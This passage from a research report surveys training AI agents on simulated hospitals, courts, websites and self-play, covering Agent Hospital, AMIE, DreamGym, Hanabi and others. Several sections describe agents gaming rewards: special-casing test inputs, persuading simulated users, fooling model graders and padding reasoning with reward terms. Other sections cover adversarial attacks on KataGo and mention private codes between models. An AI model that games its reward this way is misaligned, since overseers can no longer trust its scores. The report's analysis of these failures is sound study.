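### The full set of exam questions

Version 3 gives much better evidence, because it uses the whole MedQA test set of 1,273 questions and four models. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers. "Direct" means the model answers right away, and "chain of thought" means it writes out its reasoning first. In MedAgents, several copies of a model play specialists and discuss the question. Medprompt is a prompting method from Microsoft that combines worked examples, written reasoning and a vote among several attempts.

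| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | MedAgents | Medprompt | MedAgent-Zero | MedAgent-Zero with MedQA's training questions | *MedAgent-Zero's lead over Medprompt, in questions* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.29 | 64.02 | 66.30 | 73.76 | 74.31 | 76.83 | *7* |
| GPT-4 | 78.16 | 83.11 | 84.45 | 89.47 | 89.71 | 91.20 | *3* |
| GPT-4o | 88.22 | 90.42 | 89.24 | 91.52 | 92.22 | 92.77 | *9* |
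| o1-preview | 95.05 | – | – | 95.36 | 96.15 | 96.15 | *10* |

With GPT-3.5, MedAgent-Zero answers about 204 more questions correctly than the same model answering directly. The advantage shrinks to 51 questions with GPT-4o and 14 with o1-preview, presumably because these stronger models have already learned most of what the libraries contain.

MedAgent-Zero's lead over Medprompt is too small to mean much by itself. It scores higher with all four models, which is some evidence of a real difference. But Li and colleagues also used MedQA to compare retrieval settings, and found that three cases and four rules worked best. Choosing settings on the test questions can easily add a few correct answers, so it is fairer to say that MedAgent-Zero roughly matches Medprompt. That is still a respectable result, because the original Medprompt takes its worked examples from MedQA's training questions and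 MedAgent-Zero doesn't need them, though adding those questions to its case library did raise its score with three of the four models.

In one example of how retrieval can help, a question asks for the best treatment for a patient with an overactive thyroid. MedAgents chose propranolol, which relieves the symptoms without treating the cause. Medprompt chose radioiodine, which Li and colleagues consider unsuitable for this patient's age and sex. MedAgent-Zero retrieved one case that pointed to Graves' disease, the usual cause, and another that stressed the patient's age, and correctly chose methimazole.

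It is unclear whether such cases need to come from a simulated hospital. An experiment in version 3 removes one library at a time and shows that both help, the rules perhaps more than the cases. But the case library mixes simulated patients with questions made from documents, and no experiment removes the patients but keeps the documents. Eleven of the 32 departments, such as anatomy and biochemistry, have no patients, so their agents can only learn by reading.

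Li and colleagues also found that accuracy on MedQA's respiratory questions generally rose with practice in the simulation. They call this preliminary evidence that skills from the virtual world apply in the real one. However, their real-world test consists of exam questions, which describe a patient in a tidy paragraph and offer a few answers, one of which is right. Real patients may leave things out, have several illnesses at once, or have no condition that a doctor can identify.

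### What people contributed

MedAgent-Zero is "zero" in the narrow sense that no doctor wrote a diagnosis for any training patient. People still supplied a great deal, including the text that OpenAI's models learned from. The facts about each disease come from Baidu Health Encyclopedia, a Chinese reference site. Its entry on COVID-19 lists the symptoms, the typical findings in blood tests and chest X-rays, and the treatment for mild, moderate and severe cases. Li and colleagues chose the diseases using a list of common ones on DXY, a Chinese medical website, and asked GPT-4 for more where a department had too few. People also checked generated cases by hand for the first version, and in version 3 they picked examples of well-written rules for the model to imitate.

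Hospitals differ in how they divide medicine into departments, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4 sort all of MedQA's *test* questions by department and used the resulting 32 categories. This didn't reveal any answers to the agents, but it fitted the hospital's curriculum to the exam later used to evaluate them. Agents trained in a hospital designed without the test questions might have scored lower.

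### How close it is to AlphaGo Zero

Agent Hospital comes closer to meeting the scoring condition than any of the other five conditions behind AlphaGo Zero's success. The program compares the agent's diagnosis with a disease fixed in advance, so the agent can't earn credit by sounding convincing. However, the score is only as reliable as the simulated case, whereas a score in Go is correct by definition.

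The simulator differs more from Go, where a player who makes a mistake must continue from the resulting position. In Agent Hospital, a language model writes the symptoms and test reports before the doctor agent does anything. The program also poses each decision as a separate question, and the diagnosis question already includes the test results, so ordering the wrong test doesn't seem to make the diagnosis any harder.

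AlphaGo Zero always faced an opponent of its own strength. Agent Hospital is not a zero-sum game, since the patients don't try to defeat the doctor agent, and they don't become harder to diagnose as it improves. The agent keeps meeting the same mix of cases after it can solve 95% of them, which leaves it little to learn from. AlphaGo Zero also started from random play, while GPT-3.5 could already diagnose 77% of the patients before it had treated any.

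The most important difference is in how improvements build on each other. In AlphaGo Zero, each round of search improved the network that guided the next round. Agent Hospital has no search, but retrieval plays a loosely similar role, because the model performs better with its libraries than without them. However, the model's weights never change, so it doesn't absorb what the libraries contain, and without them it would perform no better than it did at the start. Li and colleagues list the frozen model first among the limitations they hope to overcome.

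MedAgent-Zero is more like a student who keeps good notes than a program that teaches itself Go. Such notes can be very useful, and people can read and correct them, which may be an advantage in a hospital. But AlphaGo Zero's success gives little reason to expect that note-taking will lead to superhuman medical skill.

### In real clinics

Agent Hospital moved quickly into real hospitals. In November 2024 Tsinghua launched an internal test version of an "AI doctor" based on the virtual hospital, and on 26 April 2025 it inaugurated the Tsinghua AI Agent Hospital. Tsinghua University (2025) said pilot operations would begin at Beijing Tsinghua Changgung Hospital and its online counterpart, in departments including general practice, ophthalmology and respiratory medicine. Wei (2025), in *AI medical system starts real-world testing*, reports that the system took its first human patient in an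 internal test that July.

The agents assist human doctors, who make every final decision. Before an appointment, a patient enters symptoms and uploads old prescriptions and test reports, and the system arranges them into a history. During the appointment, it drafts the medical record and suggests tests, diagnoses and treatments.

Tairex, a company that grew out of the Tsinghua institute, opened the system to a public test at the end of November 2025. Wei (2026), in *Tsinghua's AI healthcare system test bridges hope and caution amid global scrutiny*, describes extended trials in six hospitals in Beijing and two in the Guangxi region. One of the patients Wei spoke to, an 80-year-old woman, felt better prepared for her visits but wondered who would be liable if the AI's advice harmed someone.

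According to the *Beijing Daily* article *已开设26个科室，清华AI医院越来越“聪明* (July 2026), the agents in this system still practise first on more than a million AI patients, and each doctor's personal assistant starts as one of these trained agents. The assistant then also learns from the doctor it works with. More than 40 doctors at the Changgung hospital were using the system by then, and one neurologist had used it with over 1,400 patients. The project's leader, Liu Yang, described it as still in targeted testing.

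The article also reports that doctors worked 30% more efficiently than before, and that they accepted over 90% of an assistant's suggestions once it had handled 200 cases with them. *多智能体协同生态系统将构建医生分身智能体* (马, 2026), an October report in *Science and Technology Daily*, adds that the efficiency figure is based on how long outpatient visits took, and that 18 of the hospital's departments were testing the system in their clinics.

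Neither figure measures how much training on simulated patients helped. An assistant that drafts records would save time even if it had never practised on anyone. The acceptance rate comes from assistants that had already handled 200 real cases, so it reflects what they learned from both the simulation and their doctors. It also counts any suggestion a doctor accepted as good, whether or not the patient got better.

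In October 2026 Tairex announced a system in which agents from several specialties review a case together, which addresses another limitation that Li and colleagues had listed. In the company's example, an endocrinology agent considers a beta-blocker for a patient with palpitations, and a respiratory agent warns that some beta-blockers can narrow the airways of someone with asthma. Tairex did not name a hospital that would use the system or give a starting date in the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Tairex Introduces AI System for Joint Review of Complex Medical Cases* (2026). Tairex now reports 54 AI doctors and an accuracy above 96% on MedQA. That score adds little to the case for simulated training, since o1-preview had already reached 95% in 2024 by answering the questions directly.

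No published trial appears to have tested whether practice on simulated patients makes the agents more useful in a clinic. Such a trial could give some doctors an assistant with the experience from the simulation and others the same model without it, then compare diagnoses and patients' outcomes. The closest published work seems to be on an eye clinic. *Chinese Clinic Uses AI on Real Ophthalmology Patients* (Parker, 2026) reports that a team from Tsinghua and the Changgung hospital has used a system called AI-TEC in eye consultations since November 2025 and has described its first lessons in *Nature Medicine*. But it is unclear whether AI-TEC learned from simulated patients, so a good result there would not show that the virtual hospital works.

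## Knowledge bases and language models as simulators

In Agent Hospital, an encyclopedia and a language model fill the role that the rules of Go had in AlphaGo Zero. Other projects use web pages, legal filings, medical databases or models that imitate websites. How much an agent can learn from such a substitute depends on what errors it contains and whether the agent can earn reward by exploiting them.

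### Three kinds of simulator

Some simulators consist of exact rules. The rules of Go define the game completely, so a program that applies them simulates it exactly. The same is true of a proof checker, which tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones. Errors can still enter when people translate a problem into the rules. If a mathematician leaves out a condition when writing a theorem in formal language, the statement may become trivial, and an agent can earn its reward without proving the intended theorem. An agent could also exploit a bug in the program. People can fix either problem once they notice it.

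Other environments run real software. When the agent deletes a file, the file is gone, so the response to each action is accurate. The test of success is usually the weak point. An agent that has to make a program pass ten tests might write code that recognises those ten inputs and returns the expected outputs. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists further drawbacks of live websites: changing pages make rewards unreliable, most sites cannot be reset to a starting state, and some actions are irreversible.

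In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), one model explores a set of apps, carries out a task of its own choosing, describes it and saves the resulting state. A second model then attempts the task from the same starting point, and a program tests success by comparing that model's changes with the saved ones. The task is known to be possible because the first model has already done it, and the test doesn't rely on a judge's opinion. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, an agent trained this way completed 59.67% of the tasks, compared with 62.65% for one trained on tasks that people had prepared. The main risk is that if the description is vague, the program will reject a sensible result that differs from the saved one.

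A language model can also act as the simulator, playing a patient, a customer or a website. This is the most flexible option, since the model can respond to actions that no programmer anticipated. But nothing forces its responses to be true or consistent. A simulated patient may deny having a fever, then say two turns later that they have one. A simulated shop may confirm an order that the real shop would reject.

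An agent can exploit such errors without intending to cheat. Suppose a simulated customer sometimes agrees because the agent sounds confident, and the agent earns a reward whenever the customer agrees. GRPO will then make a confident tone more likely, whether or not the agent's advice is good.

Models that grade answers have similar weaknesses. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone might mislead a grader. Without written criteria, the models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, roughly what guessing between two answers would achieve. With criteria, it ranged from 64% to 84%. The examples were deliberately difficult, but an agent in training may well produce more and more answers like them, because misleading answers earn undeserved rewards.

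For this reason, it matters whether the language model controls the reward or only the conversation. Agent Hospital's doctor agents could learn the quirks of the simulated patients, but they couldn't improve their scores through persuasion.

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment is correct, but have done much less work on its diversity, complexity and fidelity (how closely it matches the real situation). Fidelity matters a great deal for a simulated patient but hardly at all in Go, where the simulated game is the real game.

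### Four jobs for a knowledge base

A knowledge base is a store of domain facts written by people. It can make a language-model simulator more accurate by doing one or more of four jobs:

- **Choosing the hidden facts of a case.** These might be the disease a patient has or the events behind a lawsuit.
- **Constraining what the simulator says.** If the entry on shingles describes a painful rash, the model should not write a patient whose only symptom is a cough.
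- **Supplying the answer key.** The knowledge base may contain the correct diagnosis, date or legal provision.
- **Serving as the agent's reference.** The agent can look things up as it works, as a doctor or lawyer would.

Agent Hospital relies heavily on the second job, but its designers decide how many patients have each disease.

Using the same source to simulate an environment and grade the agent can hide the source's errors. If an encyclopedia wrongly lists a drug as safe in pregnancy, and it supplies both the simulated patients' outcomes and the answer key, an agent that prescribes the drug to pregnant patients will get full marks. Only a test based on a different source would reveal the mistake.

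Even an encyclopedia without errors specifies less than the rules of Go do. For any position and legal move, the rules determine exactly one next position, even if nobody has seen it before. An encyclopedia describes typical cases. It may explain that shingles causes a painful rash without giving the share of patients with a painful rash who have shingles. It probably doesn't describe how the disease looks in someone who also has eczema and takes a drug that suppresses the immune system. It may not mention patients who have the pain but never develop the rash. When a simulated case depends on one of these missing facts, the language model has to guess.

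### How true facts can teach the wrong diagnosis

An invented example shows how much the missing frequencies can matter. Suppose a simulator produces patients with two diseases, A and B, in equal numbers. A certain finding occurs in 90% of patients with A and 30% of patients with B, and the simulator reproduces both figures correctly. Among simulated patients with the finding, the probability of A is

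P(A | finding) = (0.90 × 0.50) / (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50) = 0.75

An agent that diagnoses A whenever it sees the finding will be right three times out of four. Now suppose that A makes up only 5% of real cases and B the other 95%:

P(A | finding) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14

In a real clinic, the same habit would produce a wrong diagnosis for about 86% of the patients with the finding.

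More simulated patients would not correct this, because they would bring the agent's estimate of the probability of A closer to the simulator's 75%, which is 61 percentage points too high. The estimate would typically be within about 4 points of 75% after 100 patients with the finding, and within about 0.4 points after 10,000.

The designers can match the mix of diseases to real frequencies if they know them. Li and colleagues note that they can easily control the distribution of patients in Agent Hospital by age, gender, country and disease. But the right frequencies differ between a village clinic and a specialist hospital, and an encyclopedia may not give them for either.

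Even with the realistic mix of 5% of patients with A and 95% with B, language models may write patients who are too typical. If the model gave the finding to 99% of patients with A and only 5% of those with B, the agent would learn that a patient with the finding has a 0.51 probability of having A, when the true figure is 0.14.

The best diagnosis for a set of symptoms depends on how common each disease is, so a simulator that gets those frequencies wrong can teach an agent the wrong diagnosis. AlphaGo Zero did not have this problem, because a winning move in Go wins however rarely the position comes up.

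### Simulated consultations and trials

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. Tu, Palepu and colleagues trained it partly on simulated consultations (*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, 2024). Unlike Agent Hospital's doctors, AMIE learned through changes to its weights.

For each medical condition, the program retrieved 60 passages from the web: 20 about the people who get it, 20 about its symptoms and 20 about its management. After another model removed irrelevant passages, AMIE used the rest to write a description of a patient. Copies of AMIE then played the patient, the doctor and a moderator who decided when the conversation was over.

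Another copy acted as a critic. It knew the true diagnosis and commented on the doctor's empathy, accuracy and choice of questions. The doctor then used the comments to interview the same patient again from the beginning. After two rounds, the improved conversations became training data for the next version of AMIE.

Each round of AMIE's training used 11,686 simulated conversations: four for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 less common ones. The less common conditions accounted for 79% of these conversations. This mix is reasonable for teaching a model about many diseases but poor for teaching it how often they occur. AMIE had other data that might correct the imbalance, including 89,027 transcripts of real medical conversations and thousands of exam questions.

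Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors in a blinded study of 149 cases, with trained actors as the patients. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 28 of 32 measures. The doctors were at some disadvantage because they weren't used to consulting by text chat. The study also tested the whole system, so it can't show how much the simulated conversations contributed. A separate comparison found that conversations were better after the critic's comments than before, but AMIE did the rating. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated patients didn't cover the full range of real patients' backgrounds, personalities and motivations.

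*AgentCourt* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to law, using Agent Hospital's note-taking approach. It starts with claims and defences from 1,000 civil cases in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Two lawyer agents argue each case before a judge agent, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Afterwards, the lawyers write down useful laws, lessons about strategy and a case summary, which they can retrieve in later trials.

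The test, CourtBench, has 124 multiple-choice questions about what a lawyer should say next. The table below shows how much the stored text helped.

| System | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65 | 52.42% |
| GPT-4o-mini that can look up cases in a database | 72 | 58.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini after 1,000 simulated trials | 80 | 64.52% |
| GPT-4o, a larger model | 82 | 66.13% |

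Of the 15 additional correct answers, seven came from giving the model a case database and eight from the simulated trials. The gain from the trials is encouraging, but it is weak evidence in a test of this size. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the first draft of the questions, although senior lawyers checked and revised them.

AgentCourt has no answer key for the trials themselves. A language model decides who wins, so a lawyer agent might learn arguments that win in the simulation but would fail in a real court. Comparisons by human lawyers offer some reassurance. They preferred the trained agent's professional knowledge to that of the version that used only a case database in 70% of cases. Most of the benefit seems to have come within the first 500 trials. The lawyers preferred the professional knowledge of the agent with 1,000 trials in 80% of cases when comparing it with an agent with 200, but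 in only 52.5% when comparing it with one with 500.

### Documents, search engines and graphs

A language model can use the knowledge base to write questions and answer keys instead of playing a person. This avoids the problem of a simulated patient that is inconsistent or a judge that accepts wrong answers too easily.

In SPICE, one model plays two roles. As the challenger, it reads a passage from one of 20,000 web documents and writes a question whose answer is in the text. As the reasoner, it answers the question without seeing the document. A rule then compares the reasoner's answer with the challenger's. For example, early in training, the challenger read a passage about the solar system and asked for the diameter of the Moon. Later, it used the same passage to write a problem about an alien planet with perfect solar eclipses, which the reasoner could solve only by comparing ratios of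 size and distance.

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model on questions it writes from documents raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from 35.8 to 44.9 on a set of mathematics and reasoning tests. R-Zero, in which the model writes questions without documents, reached 39.5. The two methods differ in other ways, but in a comparison within SPICE, the score was also higher with documents (43.9) than without them (40.7).

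Although people wrote none of the questions, their choice of documents affected what the model learned. With mathematical documents alone, it averaged 53.4 on mathematics and 29.8 on general reasoning. With general documents alone, it averaged 44.4 and 37.0.

In *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), a proposer and a solver both use a search engine over English Wikipedia. The proposer turns a chain of facts from different pages into a question, and the solver has to find the same answer. On seven question-answering tests, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 32.6% accuracy, compared with 32.7% for Search-R1, a similar agent trained on questions and answers from people. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Dr. Zero averaged 37.2% and Search-R1 38.4%. Both Dr. Zero figures come from the round of training with the highest average on these tests, so they are slightly inflated.

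Dr. Zero nearly matched training on human questions partly because the agent used the same search engine and the same copy of Wikipedia in practice as in the test. The proposer has to support each step with a retrieved passage, which Yue and colleagues say reduces incorrect and ambiguous answers in the answer keys but does not eliminate them.

A knowledge graph can check the reasoning as well as the answer. It stores facts as links between two things, such as "drug X treats disease Y". Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, used a graph based on the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical terms and relationships. They generated questions by following one to three links and having a language model turn the path into a multiple-choice case. The reward had two parts. A right answer earned 0.1 and a wrong one −1. The model then earned a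 bonus if its reasoning mentioned the things on the path:

coverage = (terms from the path that appear in the reasoning) / (all terms on the path)

bonus = 1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if at least two terms appear, up to a maximum of 1.5

A repetition penalty reduces the bonus to discourage the model from listing terms over and over. Kansal and Jha had also tried rewarding the apparent quality of the model's thinking, but this led the model to produce useless chains of reasoning.

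The formula can still score a wrong answer above a right one. A wrong answer that mentions every term on the path can earn −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, while a right answer that reaches the conclusion by a different route and mentions none of the terms earns only 0.1. Most right answers will probably mention some of the terms, but a model can also earn reward for using the right terms in a bad argument.

Combining true facts can also produce a dubious case. In a sample question from the paper, a man with a tumour in his intestine has low antibody levels. The correct option attributes this to protein loss caused by diarrhoea and an overactive complement system, part of the immune system. But his complement levels are normal, which doesn't support the second cause. The option is still the best of the four, but a doctor would have reason to object to it.

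Kansal and Jha report that their 14-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions. But the test questions, training questions and rewards all came from the same knowledge graph, so the result is stronger evidence that the model learned the graph than that it would do well with patients. Reinforcement learning alone was not enough to produce this result. The model also needed the knowledge in the worked reasoning examples it trained on first.

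The table below shows which jobs human-written material does in each system.

| System | Material | Hidden facts or problems | Constraints on the simulator | Answer key | Agent's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Hospital | Encyclopedia and medical documents | Patient's details, but not the mix of diseases | Yes | Disease chosen in advance | Through stored cases and rules |
| AMIE | Lists of conditions and web passages | Yes | Yes | Diagnosis shown to the critic | No |
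| AgentCourt | Claims and defences from real cases | Yes | Yes | None; a model acts as judge | Notes that the agents write |
| SPICE | Web documents | Yes | No simulated person | Yes | No |
| Dr. Zero | Wikipedia | Yes | No simulated person | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge-graph rewards | Medical graph | Yes | No simulated person | Yes, including the path | No |

### A model that imagines the environment

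DreamGym, the system that Chen, Zhao and colleagues built at Meta, replaces the environment with a language model. If the agent clicks "add to basket", the model generates reasoning about what would happen and then a description of the next page. The description leaves out irrelevant detail, such as the page's formatting code, so the simulation takes less compute. The model also determines whether the agent has completed the task.

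The model learns how the real environments behave from recordings of agents using them, with explanations of why each action had its effect. During a simulation, it also receives the history of the current attempt and retrieves similar past experiences. Removing the history made the simulated pages less consistent, and removing the reasoning step lowered the agent's success rate on WebShop, a shopping benchmark, from 63.9% to 55.8%.

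The table below averages the success rates over three language models and two training algorithms. ALFWorld consists of household tasks, and WebArena consists of tasks on realistic websites. A transition is one action and its result.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 real transitions | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| DreamGym only | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| DreamGym, then 5,000 real transitions | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

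Imagined practice was nearly as good as real practice on WebShop. It was clearly worse on ALFWorld, but a small amount of real practice made up the difference. The gain on WebArena was large in relative terms, though the agents still failed at most tasks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues write that their agents' success rates there exceeded 30%, but the results they report range from 9.1% to 14.5%.

"DreamGym only" means that the agent never practiced in the real environment, though the model that simulated the environment was trained on recordings from the real one. These recordings are a kind of knowledge base, which DreamGym uses to get more practice out of limited real data. A fairly small set can suffice. With 10,000 recorded transitions, the system could train an agent to succeed at more than half of the WebShop tasks.

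Its weak point is the reward, because the same model predicts the result of an action and scores it as a success or failure. An agent might therefore learn to produce actions that the model scores as successful but that don't work in the real environment. Testing there reveals these failures, which is one reason the 5,000 real transitions are valuable.

### Simulated practice in released models

Developers of widely used models have combined these approaches. Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025), an open-weight model from China, describes more than 3,000 real software tools and 20,000 invented ones. Language models played users with different personalities, and a simulator produced the tools' responses and tracked the changes made by earlier actions. Another model judged each conversation against written criteria, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on the successful ones. Moonshot used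 real software for programming tasks.

Kimi K2 imitated conversations that had already passed the judge, so it had less opportunity to discover the judge's weaknesses than an agent that practised against the judge for thousands of rounds. The judge could still approve a misleading conversation, which Kimi K2 would then learn to imitate.

DeepSeek relied more on code. Its report on DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) describes 1,827 synthetic environments for general tasks such as planning a trip. An agent filled a database, wrote tools for using it, and then wrote a task, a solution and a program to check the solution. The solution could access the database only through the tools. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model could solve at least once in 100 attempts. A language model designed the environments, but ordinary code ran them, so the same action always had the same effect. The remaining risk was a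 badly written checking program.

Developers also use simulated people to test agents before release. *VISTA* (2026) describes a toolkit that builds a simulated user from a profile, a goal and relevant domain knowledge. Its mock tools follow the structure of the product's database and return the error messages that a real user would see. A simulated user who is too patient or too clear can make an agent look better than it is, although an agent that is only tested in the simulator doesn't learn from the simulator's mistakes.

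### Does the practice transfer?

There is good evidence that simulated practice can help agents in environments they didn't train on. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning on its synthetic general tasks alone improved the model's scores on several outside tests of tool use, while training only on programming and search did not. Liu, Belli and colleagues found that practice on self-generated tasks gave agents a better starting point for later training on human-prepared tasks in all three environments they tried.

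How well training transfers seems to depend on how similar the two environments are. WebShop and WebArena both involve websites, and agents trained in DreamGym's version of either one also did well on the other. Their performance dropped significantly when they moved to the household tasks in ALFWorld.

Most of these "real" environments are simulations too. WebShop is an artificial shop and ALFWorld is an artificial house, so DreamGym's results show that an agent trained in an imitation of a simulator can work in the simulator itself. Real customers and houses vary in ways that neither includes. Similarly, AMIE's 2024 study used actors, who may describe symptoms more clearly than most patients do.

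A newer version of AMIE later interviewed 100 real patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Independent evaluators found its diagnoses similar in quality to those of the clinic's doctors, but judged the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

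This is strong evidence that a conversational AI can be useful in a clinic, but not that training in simulation transfers to one. The new version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, without any medical fine-tuning, whereas the 2024 version had been trained on simulated consultations. The team did use simulated patients while developing the new system's instructions, so simulation helped them improve the agent without training the model.

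## Self-play in zero-sum games, and outside them

AlphaGo Zero trained by playing against itself, so it didn't need a simulated patient or customer. There is a mathematical argument for why self-play can lead to unbeatable play in games like Go, but it applies only when two players have exactly opposite interests, and a doctor and a patient don't.

### The guarantee

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value, *v*. Alice has a strategy that earns her at least *v* on average whatever Bob does, and Bob has one that holds her to at most *v*. These strategies may involve chance. In rock-paper-scissors, *v* is 0, and a player secures it by choosing each action at random with equal probability. No opponent can beat this strategy on average, but it doesn't exploit bad play either, earning an average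 of 0 even against someone who always plays rock.

The theorem doesn't give a method for finding such a strategy. One method is for both players to learn with vanishing regret. Alice's *regret* is the total she would have scored over all the rounds so far by always playing her best single action, minus the total she did score. If she lost 10 points in 100 rounds and would have won 20 by always playing paper, her regret is 30, or 0.3 per round. Regret *vanishes* if the average per round approaches 0 as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does.

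A simple method with this property is regret matching, which chooses action *a* with probability

σ(a) = max(0, R(a)) / Σ_b max(0, R(b))

Here R(a) is how much more Alice would have earned so far by always playing *a*. If R is 30 for paper, 10 for rock and negative for scissors, she plays paper 75% of the time and rock 25%. If no R is positive, she picks at random.

Suppose that Alice and Bob both learn this way until neither has a regret of more than ε per round. Let *u* be Alice's average payoff. The proof that her average strategy is nearly unbeatable has three steps:

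1. Any fixed action would have earned Alice, per round, what it earns against Bob's average strategy. Her regret is at most ε, so this is at most u + ε. Bob's average strategy therefore holds her to u + ε, and *v* cannot be higher than that.
2. The game is zero-sum, so Bob's average payoff is −u. By the same reasoning, he can earn at most −u + ε against Alice's average strategy, which means that it earns her at least u − ε against any opponent.
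3. Since *u* is at least v − ε, Alice's average strategy secures at least v − 2ε.

As ε shrinks, her average strategy approaches one that no opponent can beat, but this can be slow. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a worst-case rate for regret matching at which halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

The proof applies to the average of all the strategies a player has used, and the latest one may be much worse. Suppose each new version of a rock-paper-scissors program plays whatever beats the version before it. If the first plays rock, the next three play paper, scissors and rock. The fourth version is identical to the first, even though every version beats its predecessor in every game. An opponent can always beat the latest version with a single action. The average of the first 100 versions is 34% rock, 33% paper and 33% scissors,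 and the best reply to it wins only 0.01 points per game on average. Methods with vanishing regret change their strategies more gradually, but the latest strategy can still cycle.

No proof of this kind covered AlphaGo Zero's training. The program played with its best recent network rather than an average of all its networks, that network learned to estimate values from a tiny sample of possible positions, and nobody showed that its regret vanished. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that a related algorithm converges in two-player zero-sum games, but only for a version that stores an exact value for every state. Because both players in Go can see the whole board, unbeatable play doesn't require randomness, and a single network could in principle achieve it. The evidence that AlphaGo Zero came close was its results against the opponents it played.

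### How to beat a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero, but they kept it frozen while the adversary trained. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

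The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under Tromp-Taylor scoring. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and not respond when the whole ring was about to be captured. The new adversary won 72% of games even when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, compared with 1,600 for AlphaGo Zero.

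The adversaries are not good at Go, and amateurs can beat them. Yet they can beat KataGo, which can beat the best professionals, so the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo probably missed the weakness because it trained against copies of itself, and nothing in that training pushed the copies towards positions that exposed it. More search helped, but the search relied on a network that misjudged those positions.

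KataGo's developers then started a few tenths of a percent of its training games from positions with these rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47% of games against a network from May 2023. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a new adversary that won 56% of games against a network from May 2024. That network had received more than twice as much of the defensive training and ran 65,536 simulations per move. A human expert could copy the attacks. These results show that similar weaknesses remained at least a year and a half after the first was discovered, despite the training against it. They don't settle how vulnerable the current networks are, because KataGo has continued to train.

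### Conventions

When players need to cooperate, self-play has a more basic problem, which is that they can learn conventions that fail with partners they didn't train with. Suppose one player sees whether a patient is urgent or routine and shows a red or green card. The other sees only the card and has to say whether the patient is urgent or routine. Both score 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One team may learn to use red for urgent, while another learns to use green. Each team scores 1 when its own members play together, but a player from one team paired with a player from the other will get every case wrong and score 0.

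Every player in this example has zero regret, since nobody could have scored higher with their own partner. The proof fails in its second step, which relied on Bob's payoff being −*u*, because here both players receive *u*. Bob's low regret now means that he can't raise the shared score by changing his play, but a different partner might still lower it.

The private code that two language models might develop is a convention of this kind. *Self-Play By Analogy*, an online forum post, compares it to the dialects that form among isolated groups of people. Isolated chess players, by contrast, should end up with roughly the same strategies as everyone else, because bad strategies lose.

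Experiments with games have confirmed that agents trained by self-play can learn conventions that fail with other partners. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes 30 training runs on a tiny signalling game, in which players from different runs often failed to coordinate because they had learned different conventions. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an agent earned 240 points with a copy of itself, but 4.6 with a partner that didn't share its convention that the two move around each other clockwise.

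The best-known tests use Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and try to play the cards in order for a maximum of 25 points. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes two agents that had learned conflicting conventions. One hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and the other took this to mean "play your second card".

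Hu and colleagues' solution, other-play, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels. Swapping the colours in Hanabi doesn't change the game, so during training each agent sees them in a different random order, and a code based on a particular colour stops working. Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two that were trained separately match about one time in nine. Agents trained by other-play choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that a separately trained partner can identify.

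The table below shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. The "extra task" trains an agent to predict whether its own cards are playable.

| Training | With itself | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
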